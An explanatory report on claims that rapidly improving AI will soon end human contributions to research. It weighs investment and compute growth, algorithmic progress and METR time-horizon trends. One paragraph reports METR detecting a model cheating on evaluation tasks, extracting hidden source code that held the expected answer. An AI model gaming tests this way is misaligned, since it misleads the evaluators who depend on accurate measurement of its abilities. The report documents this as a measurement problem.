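# Does the rapid growth of AI leave human researchers only a short time to contribute?

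## The claim that researchers have only a few years left

The research window is the time left in which human researchers can add to knowledge. Some researchers at artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and some in mathematics and physics, now argue that it will close within a few years because AI is improving exponentially and will soon do research better than people. If they are right, a student who starts a five-year doctorate now may finish it after the window has closed.

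Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made the claim concisely in an August 2025 talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*. He works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, so he has a stake in the rise of AI that he predicts. He previously led a research team at Google, and according to his biography for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, he invented diffusion models, a technique that many image generators use. The talk's title echoes that of the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal's 1897 book of advice to beginners. The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch, beginning around 1950, in which human activity shapes the Earth, and the title implies that AI will soon end it.

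One of his slides reads, "I have 2-5 years to contribute intellectually to the world." Counted from the talk, that window closes between August 2027 and August 2030. He does not derive the figure. Two slides earlier, he says the consensus in San Francisco's AI laboratories is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, will arrive in 2 to 5 years, and that a "long" timeline there means 10 to 30 years. He supports the consensus with a survey of AI experts whose predicted date moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. He also reports that models did well on new questions written to imitate a mathematics benchmark, which is evidence that they had not merely memorised the answers. Finally, he says Claude had come to feel like an inept but knowledgeable and eager graduate student. It had not felt that way a year before, and he doubted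 that it would a year later.

A consensus among staff at AI laboratories is weaker evidence than it sounds. They see new systems before outsiders do, but people who expect AGI soon are also the most likely to take jobs there. Sohl-Dickstein himself urges his audience to use their beliefs about AGI when choosing a career.

He concludes that researchers should prefer ambitious, fast collaborations that finish before better AI makes them pointless. He also thinks they should take their choices seriously, because AI is still early in its exponential growth and small choices at that stage, he argues, have huge consequences. As a sign that opinion is moving, he shows an email calling the talk's abstract "bat-shit crazy" next to remarks by Barack Obama, Rishi Sunak and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt about how far AI will go. The remarks show that prominent people will now say such things in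 public, but not that the things are true.

Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician and winner of the Fields Medal, came to a similar view after using AI in his own work. While working on a proof in 2025, he identified a statement that looked true and would have been useful. He asked GPT-5, then a new OpenAI model, and it produced a proof in about 20 seconds. The proof relied on a lemma (an auxiliary result) that he had not heard of, from outside his main areas. He guessed that proving the statement himself would have taken about an hour, though he was very uncertain of this estimate. He wrote on Twitter that mathematicians seemed to have entered a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI greatly speeds up their research but still needs them.

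Gowers observed the speed-up, but his claim that researchers have only a short time left is a prediction. By his own figures, AI was about 180 times faster at one step, but he had seen that the step was worth taking, and a gain on one step is little evidence of how much faster a whole proof would go. A year later he was gloomier. OpenAI had just published what it presented as a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. In Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, Gowers said he did not want to say it was all over, "but I certainly don't want to say it's not all over."

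Others have since voiced the same expectation. *AI usage in string theory, a case study* (2026), a string theorist's trial of AI tools, ends with the question of whether physics is about to enter a golden age of people working with AI, before theory no longer needs people at all. One respondent to *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) had rarely seen AI solve their own problems at the first attempt, but did not expect that to last. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the same time that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told the reporter of Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would "very shortly" be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians currently do. But the same reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians, and many were optimistic about their own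 work in the near future. A fair number seemed to expect AI to keep complementing human talent. People who know the work well disagree, and they are relying on judgement rather than measurements.

### The steps of the argument

Neither Sohl-Dickstein nor Gowers sets the reasoning out in full. Put in order, it has six steps:

1. Investment in AI grows exponentially, and AI capability grows exponentially with it.
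2. The growth continues long enough to bring AI to the level of human researchers.
3. AI then surpasses people at research.
4. Once AI has surpassed them, people stop contributing to knowledge.
5. So the research window is short.
6. So what each researcher chooses to do now matters more than such choices usually do.

Any of these four premises can fail on its own. Investment might keep growing while capability slows, if each further gain costs more than the last. Chips or electricity might run out, or investors might lose patience, before AI reaches the required level. AI might take on longer and harder tasks but never learn which questions are worth asking. It might surpass every human researcher and still leave people something useful to add, as a weaker colleague can on a strong team. Even if all four premises hold, the time left is short only if the growth is fast, since slow exponential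 growth could take decades to reach the same level.

The move from step 5 to step 6 is the least secure, because a short window makes researchers' time scarce but doesn't make what they produce in that time important. It could even make their results less important. If AI would prove a theorem in 2029 anyway, a person who proves it in 2026 has only brought the proof forward by three years. Reaching step 6 requires a further premise, that early choices settle later outcomes, which the first five steps don't provide.

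The conclusion depends on which step fails. If AI growth stalls, researchers have longer to contribute. If people can still add something to the work of superior AI, their time to contribute may not end at all. If only the last step fails, researchers have a short time left and no special influence during it.

A chain like this is also less probable than it feels. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 41% chance. The chance of a short window could still be higher than that, because it could come about in other ways. For example, a single better algorithm could carry AI past human researchers with no further growth in spending.

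### Exponential growth, doubling time and e-folding time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time, T, is how long it takes to double. If the quantity starts at 1, its size after a time t is

x(t) = 2^(t/T).

If some measure of AI doubles every six months, it will reach 16 times its starting value after two years and 1,024 times after five. The two ends of Sohl-Dickstein's "2-5 years" would therefore correspond to very different machines.

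The e-folding time is how long a quantity takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. It equals the doubling time divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so a doubling time of six months gives an e-folding time of about 8.7 months. Mathematicians tend to prefer the e-folding time because it gives a simpler formula, x(t) = e^(t/τ), where τ is the e-folding time. Sohl-Dickstein tells researchers to keep their projects shorter than "the characteristic timescale of the exponential", which most naturally means the e-folding time, though he does not define the phrase.

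The formula also gives the time until AI can replace human researchers. If AI must first grow by a factor of M, that takes log₂(M) doublings, or T × log₂(M), where T is the doubling time. The table shows the result for two guesses about M and two doubling times.

| Growth still needed | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000-fold | 5.0 years | 10.0 years |

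If the doubling time is six months, underestimating the difficulty of research by a factor of ten makes the predicted date only 20 months too early. But assuming a doubling time half as long as the true one cuts the predicted wait in half. This helps explain why people who believe in fast growth are so unmoved by the objection that research is harder than it looks. The objection is stronger if research needs something that growth in the measured quantity can't supply, because then M does not exist and the formula gives no date.

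An exponential curve grows by the same factor every year, so no point on it is inherently early or late. The claim that AI is "early in the exponential" is therefore a prediction about how long the growth will last, which the curve so far cannot settle.

### Three end points

This report has so far taken the window to close when AI "surpasses people at research", a phrase that covers at least three different events. Sohl-Dickstein thinks that such distinctions will come to look unimportant. He compares AGI with the invention of the aeroplane. A machine glided 100 metres in 1901, flew under power for 59 seconds in 1903 before crashing, and flew for 38 minutes under control in 1905. Nobody now cares which of these was the first real flight. But the dates span four years, about as long as the whole window he allows himself, so the definition would have mattered a good deal to someone deciding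 in 1901 whether to begin a four-year project on gliders.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argues in a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence that the nearer a milestone seems, the more its definition matters. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, she says, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast time remaining.

The least demanding end point is when AI beats the best people at a given research task. AI reaches it at different times for different tasks. When Gowers put his question to GPT-5, AI may already have reached or nearly reached that point in proving a stated lemma, but Gowers still had to choose the lemma. A researcher who has lost one task to AI has others left, and may get more done than before.

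A stricter end point is that a team of only AI systems beats a team of only people, which requires AI to do the whole job, including the parts it does badly. Cotra uses the word "parity" for nearly the same thing. In her test, AI has reached parity in a field when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people. Even a highly mechanised field like farming can be far from parity. She estimates that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but by 100% without people, because tractors can't run a farm by themselves.

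The last end point comes when adding a person to an AI team no longer helps. Cotra calls the stage just beyond it supremacy, where output would rise if the people left. Suppose that in some field people alone produce 10 results a year, AI alone produces 100, and the two together produce 103. People still add three results a year, even though AI alone produces ten times as many as they do. Whether anyone would pay for those three is a separate question, since people also cost money and take up other people's attention. Their contribution ends only when the joint total falls to 100 or below.

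In chess, people could still contribute for years after a computer beat the world champion. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, a defeat that Chess Daily News' *the chess tech evolution* describes as the death knell for human players. Because chess is a single task, beating the best person was much the same as beating an all-human team. Yet *Modeling the Centaur* reports that in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of a person and a machine did better than the best people and the best machines playing alone. According to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers*, the person ruled out whole sets of moves, so that the computer used its time well, and compared the suggestions of different programs.

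People have since lost that role too. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that engines had for years been too strong for the strategy to make sense, and that a program now chooses between engines. Judging by the last of those tournaments, people kept adding something for at least eleven years after Deep Blue beat the best human player.

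Cotra expects research on AI itself to go much faster than chess did. She says she is guessing, but she thinks AI could just about carry on such research unaided within the next couple of years, reach parity a couple of years later, and reach supremacy within another year. AI systems at parity would be doing the research that improves AI, which chess engines never did, and they would in effect be millions of researchers where there are now thousands. She thinks this would shorten the gap between parity and supremacy to a year, from more than a decade in chess. The one-year gap depends on that acceleration. Without it, people could still be adding to knowledge well after 2030, even if AI could outperform whole human research teams by then.

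## How long investment and computing power can keep growing

Forecasts like Cotra's assume that AI will keep improving quickly, which so far has taken far more computing power, or compute, every year. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, and the chips, buildings and electricity all cost money. The length of the research window therefore depends partly on how long investors will keep spending more and how much compute their money buys.

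Better software matters too, because it lets developers do more with the same chips. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, combines the two in a quantity called effective compute. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI.) Effective compute is the compute that goes into training a model, multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the compute, it triples effective compute. And since training compute is money multiplied by what a dollar buys,

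effective compute = spending × computing power per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

When quantities multiply, the logarithms of their growth rates add. If the three factors grow by s, h and a each year, then

log(growth of effective compute) = log s + log h + log a.

If spending stops growing, the sum loses only its first term.

### How fast each factor is growing

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 4x to 6x). The cost of training has risen 3.5x a year. Computing power per dollar has risen 1.49x a year since 2023, though Epoch AI found that it hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute. On a log scale, higher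 spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth.

Spending on the wider build-out is growing more slowly than training budgets. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had capital spending (money for buildings and equipment, much of it now for AI) of about $410 billion in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned about $725 billion for the year, up 77%, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. In October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the combined plans at $720 billion to $740 billion, and third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before. Analysts' consensus forecast for 2026 was only about $485 billion in January but had reached $730 billion by July, The Next Web (2026) reported. For 2027, Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion for the large cloud companies, according to LaC News24's *Big tech,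 utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That would be about 60% more than the 2026 figure, which is still very fast growth but slower than the 77% planned for 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Training compute can't grow 5x a year indefinitely while the supply grows 2.5x, because the largest training runs would need twice the share of the world's chips every year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. A 25% share that doubled every year would reach 100% in two years. The companies can delay this limit by moving compute from other uses into training, or by training for longer, but growth in training compute will probably fall towards 2.5x a year even if investment never slows. This slowdown may have already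 started, as Ho noted in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated 6x, with a range of 1x to 50x. They placed 179 models on one scale of capability and used families of models with the same training recipe to measure how much extra compute improves capability. They then attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms. The estimate depends heavily on which family is used. Meta's LLaMA 2 models imply 4x a year, and its LLaMA 3.1 models imply 20x.

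Ho's own best guess is about 10x, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2x and 50x, though he says his guess could easily change. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives estimates of up to 60x, but for a different quantity, which is how fast the compute requirement falls for matching an existing level of ability. Matching an existing level is easier than reaching it first, since developers can train a small model on the output of a stronger one. The examples below use 3x, a cautious figure that several earlier estimates share.

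### Extending the trend in spending

If capital spending kept growing 77% a year from $725 billion, it would reach about $7.1 trillion in 2030 and $12.6 trillion in 2031. The world economy produces very roughly $120 trillion a year, so four companies would be spending about 6% of present world output in 2030, more than 10% in 2031, and all of it by 2035. AI might make the world economy grow faster, but to sustain this trend for even ten years, the extra growth would have to be enormous and come before most of the money was spent.

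So the growth rate must fall, probably well before 2035. But the next few years still matter. Four more years of 77% growth would multiply spending by almost ten, and hardware gains of 1.49x a year would multiply the computing power each dollar buys by about five. Companies would then be buying nearly 50 times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2026, not counting any gains from better algorithms.

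### What happens if spending slows

The table shows two scenarios in which spending growth drops from 1.77x a year to 1.1x, roughly that of an ordinary healthy industry, while hardware keeps improving 1.49x a year. In one, algorithms keep improving 3x a year. In the other, their improvement slows in proportion to the slowdown in computing power growth.

| | Before the cut | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms slow with compute |
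|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.77x | 1.10x | 1.10x |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49x | 1.49x | 1.49x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.00x | 3.00x | 1.75x |
| Effective compute | 7.9x | 4.9x | 2.9x |
| Doubling time | 4.0 months | 5.2 months | 7.9 months |
| Fall in logarithmic growth | – | 23% | 49% |

In the milder case, AI's logarithmic growth rate falls by only about a quarter, even though spending has almost levelled off. That result depends on the 77% annual growth figure, which covers all spending by four large companies. Training costs have grown faster, by 3.5x a year. If that slowed to 1.1x, AI's logarithmic growth rate would fall by 42%, again assuming that algorithmic progress is unaffected. A slowdown in investment would therefore slow progress most at the frontier, where budgets have grown fastest.

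There are good reasons to expect the harsher case. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, borrow a standard economic model of how research produces ideas. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E the compute for experiments, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how much harder new ideas become to find as the old ones pile up. Dividing both sides by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which means that

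growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

If the compute used for experiments grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast too. Whitfill and colleagues show that when training and experiments share a budget, an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, also grows half as fast. If human researchers are counted as well as compute, using figures for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, rather than 50%.

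Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, time horizons rose with training compute at a fairly constant rate, though they levelled off slightly at the top, and the researchers do not call the evidence decisive. They then fed the model OpenAI's own 2025 forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. The delays are long because the hardest milestones fall mostly in the period of slower spending growth.

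The model leaves out AI systems that do research and so speed up algorithmic progress without more chips. If that happens on a large scale, the model's delays no longer apply.

Algorithmic progress could also depend on compute because some innovations help more at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models, which explained less than a 10-fold gain, and further innovations from the literature added less than another 10-fold. They then trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and older LSTM networks at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3x at 10^15 operations to 26x at 3 × 10^16. On this account, most of the measured algorithmic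 progress came from a few old ideas that help more as companies buy more compute, so the gains from those ideas will slow when growth in compute slows.

Ho takes this seriously but points out that the study infers gains at 10^23 operations from experiments no larger than 10^18. He thinks better training data explains much of the progress too, and data can improve without more compute. The truth probably lies between the two right-hand columns of the table.

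### Money, chips and electricity

Money is now the most visible limit. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash their businesses bring in. Up to early 2026, spending grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so spending was on course to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon did have negative free cash flow in that quarter, meaning they spent more than they took in. Alphabet went from a surplus of $24.5 billion a year earlier to a deficit of $9.1 billion.

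Companies can spend more than they earn for as long as someone will fund them. The five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of shares. But outside investors can change their minds faster than a company's own managers. When Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft reported their third-quarter results, they lost a combined $900 billion of market value, which Business Standard attributed to worry about their exposure to AI.

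If investors refused to fund any further gap between spending and cash flow, spending could grow no faster than cash flow, or 23% a year. With the other two factors unchanged, effective compute would still grow 5.5x a year. Cash flow may also speed up, since Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter. A financial squeeze could therefore bring the slowdown forward to 2027, but AI progress would not come close to stopping. A crash that made companies cut spending outright would be worse, and the trend in cash flow is not enough to rule one out.

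Chip production limits growth even when funding is available. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified these as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, more limiting than the supply of processors. Microsoft faced a different kind of shortage and cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Such shortages delay growth, but manufacturers can relieve them by building more. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled.

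Electricity supply is slower to expand. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure in the tens of gigawatts. New chips do more work per watt, but a tenfold rise in yearly spending would probably still require companies to connect several times as much new power each year as they do now.

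A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so construction already under way gives some warning of a slowdown. Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be 2.5 times as much after 14 months, while the trend would require four times as much. Hyperion alone would therefore not keep up with the trend, though another company may open a larger site first.

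### Research ability by 2030, or slower progress

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that AI will start to hit bottlenecks in money and researchers around 2030, so either it reaches AGI by about then or its progress slows significantly. Human researchers would therefore have either a very short time to contribute or quite a long one.

The arithmetic supports the claim that growth is front-loaded. Training compute that grows 5x a year increases about 3,000-fold in five years. If growth then slowed to 1.64x a year (1.1x from spending multiplied by 1.49x from hardware), the next 3,000-fold increase would take about 16 years. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, gives a similar estimate: repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050. But if algorithms kept improving 3x a year throughout, effective compute would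 grow by the same factor in the first eight and a half years of the slowdown as in the five fast years before it. Progress would be much slower than before 2030 but still substantial.

The chance that AI reaches research ability during the years of fast growth depends on how much more effective compute it needs, and there is little evidence about that. Suppose the growth needed is anywhere from none to a trillionfold, with AI equally likely to reach research ability in each of the 12 tenfold steps. If effective compute grows 15x a year (5x from compute and 3x from algorithms), it covers about 1.2 steps a year, so the chance of reaching research ability is about 10% in each year and 49% over five years. After the slowdown, the chance drops to 6% a year, or 3% if algorithmic progress slows along with compute.

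But those percentages come from an invented range. If the range were twice as wide, the chance over the five fast years would be about 25%. If training compute grew only as fast as the supply of new chips, at 2.5x a year, the chance would be 36% even with the original range. The limits on investment are a good reason to think AI is more likely to match researchers in any given year before 2030 than in any given year afterward, but they don't show that it will probably do so by 2030.

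AI that falls short of a human researcher could still earn enough to pay for several more years of growth. The forecast in *Slowdown After 2028* applies only if there is no such commercial success, and 80,000 Hours adds that new sources of progress have appeared every couple of years. The window for human researchers could then close in the mid-2030s, between the two outcomes that the argument considers.

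### What more compute buys

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the extra compute is worth as much as its growth suggests. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving a language model's remaining error has taken about a million times as much compute, which he called "a pretty bad scaling relationship". If compute grows 5x a year, a millionfold increase takes almost nine years. But a small fall in error can bring a large gain in usefulness, so Ord's figure doesn't show how far error must fall before AI can do research.

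In a 2026 series of essays, Ord argued that most of the recent gains in reasoning came from inference scaling, which means using more compute each time a model answers a question. A company pays for training once but for inference on every use. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* warns, in its summary of one essay, that AI agents can do longer tasks but the cost of those tasks may be growing even faster. If so, AI could become able to do a researcher's work and still cost more than the researcher. Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that produced many of the recent gains, scales badly. In February 2026 he expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much". He thought companies could still increase compute for reinforcement learning about 10-fold before it matched the compute they use for basic training, and another 10-fold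 after that.

The best reply to Ord is that prices fall quickly once AI can do something at all. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI made the same reply using results from a hard mathematics benchmark, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). At those rates, research that cost $10,000 in computing would cost $100 to $400 two years later. Even if Ord is right about costs at the frontier, high costs would protect human researchers for only a couple of years.

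Ord's doubts also bear on the first premise of the argument for a short window, that capability grows exponentially along with investment. Whether it does depends on the measure. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so exponential growth in compute has produced steady gains of about 0.55 points a year. They also converted the scores into time horizons, with the formula

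time horizon = e^(3.69 × score − 4.58),

and by that measure the same steady gains become exponential growth.

Extending the line gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, against 2.65 for GPT-5. That increase is three times the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The predicted score corresponds to tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what even a score of 3 means in practice. We can use growth in investment to help predict AI's future score, but not to determine the score at which AI matches a human researcher.

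## From longer tasks to whole research projects

Time horizons are easier to relate to research than capability scores because they are measured in hours of human work, and people know roughly how long research takes. A project at an AI company might last three or four months, and a doctorate takes years. If horizons keep growing at a steady rate, we can easily calculate when they will reach those lengths, but it is much harder to tell whether a system with a year-long horizon could do a year's research.

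### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, that a computer can mark as passed or failed. They pay skilled people to do the tasks and record how long each one takes, from a few seconds to many hours. They then set AI models the same tasks and record how often each model succeeds. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so for each model they fit a falling curve, which can be written as

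P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time the task takes a person and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate.

*tdko's Shortform* (2025) reports that on METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a slope b of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

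A horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works on it. It also depends on who those people are, and METR's testers are skilled but new to the code. On some tasks that METR's own staff had already done as part of their work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A 12-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take someone who knows the code between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. The difference is probably smaller for longer tasks, because a newcomer only has to learn the code once.

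### How fast horizons have grown

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these 50% horizons:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

(GPT-5's horizon is longer here because METR re-estimated it on a larger set of tasks.)

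The doubling time depends on the starting point. The horizon doubled about every 4.7 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, but every 3.4 months from o1 to Opus 4.6. METR's own estimates vary in the same way. Its first paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) released the larger task set in January, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. Most later estimates are close to four months.

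In March 2026, METR corrected the statistical model behind the curves, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At four months per doubling, that is less than six weeks of progress.

A shortage of hard tasks is a bigger problem. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Ajeya Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that even the larger set had only 19 software tasks longer than that, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model fails so few tasks, METR can't tell how much longer a task it could complete. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

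Cheating makes the measurement even harder. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, second-hand from The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that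 the length of the tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

They fit the earlier trend well. If a 12-hour horizon in February had doubled every four months, it would have reached 40 hours in September, when OpenAI began to release Astra. But for many of the new tasks, METR estimated how long people would need instead of timing them, so the agreement may be partly luck.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

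Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) is a steadier measure because it combines many benchmarks. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues on a different scale. Each model gets a capability rating and each benchmark gets a difficulty rating, and the difference between the two predicts the model's score on that benchmark. Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models master the easier ones, provided that some models have been tested on both.

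On this index GPT-4 scored about 126, o1 142, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. In its later data, which run to September 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. So progress sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since.

Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, as a rule of thumb, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon in METR's data. At 14 points a year, horizons would double every 4.3 months. A doubling time of 89 days would require more than 20 points a year, and the index isn't rising that fast. The rule comes from METR's own measurements, so this isn't independent proof, but it is a reason to prefer an estimate of four months to one of 89 days.

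Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which would not move the frontier. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement.

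### Extending the trend

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The 50% horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, so it would have to double 3.8 times to reach a month and 7.4 times to reach a year. The longest 80% horizon that Naam gives, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, is four hours, which would have to double 5.4 times to reach a month and 9.0 times to reach a year.

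| Horizon reached | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month at 50% | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Working year at 50% | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Working month at 80% | Mid-2027 | Around the start of 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Working year at 80% | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |

The uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon affects the dates less than the doubling time does. If its true horizon was 5.3 hours, the 50% dates in the four-month column would be about five months later, and if it was 66 hours, they would be about ten months earlier. But doubling every seven months instead of every four would delay a year-long horizon by almost two years.

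Horizons could also grow faster than exponentially. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Even infinitely many doublings would then take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total. The 50% horizon would reach a working year in late 2027 and become unlimited by mid-2029. Growth could speed up like this if AI became good enough at noticing and fixing its own mistakes, because a longer project would then mostly need more of the same work.

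### Tasks that are cheap to check

Progress of this kind may already have begun on one type of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, looked at software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He tentatively estimated that, as of March 2026, the 50% horizon on these tasks was between one month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long.

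The difference comes from how AI does the work. It writes a set of tests, changes its program, runs the tests, keeps what helps and repeats. A bad decision does little harm because the next round of tests will probably reveal it. Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years each. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, although the code was poor.

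Reliability also matters less when results are easy to check. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of four will succeed 94% of the time, and the check shows which. Without an easy check, someone still has to work out which attempts succeeded.

Most AI research isn't like this. Greenblatt says that experiments at AI companies usually either are expensive to check or need judgement to devise and interpret. When he gave AI a research problem on which people had already found most of the easy improvements, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was bad at finding ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each. His trials therefore suggest horizons of months on the earlier kind of work and days on problems like this one. He also thinks AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than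 its general ability to carry out tasks.

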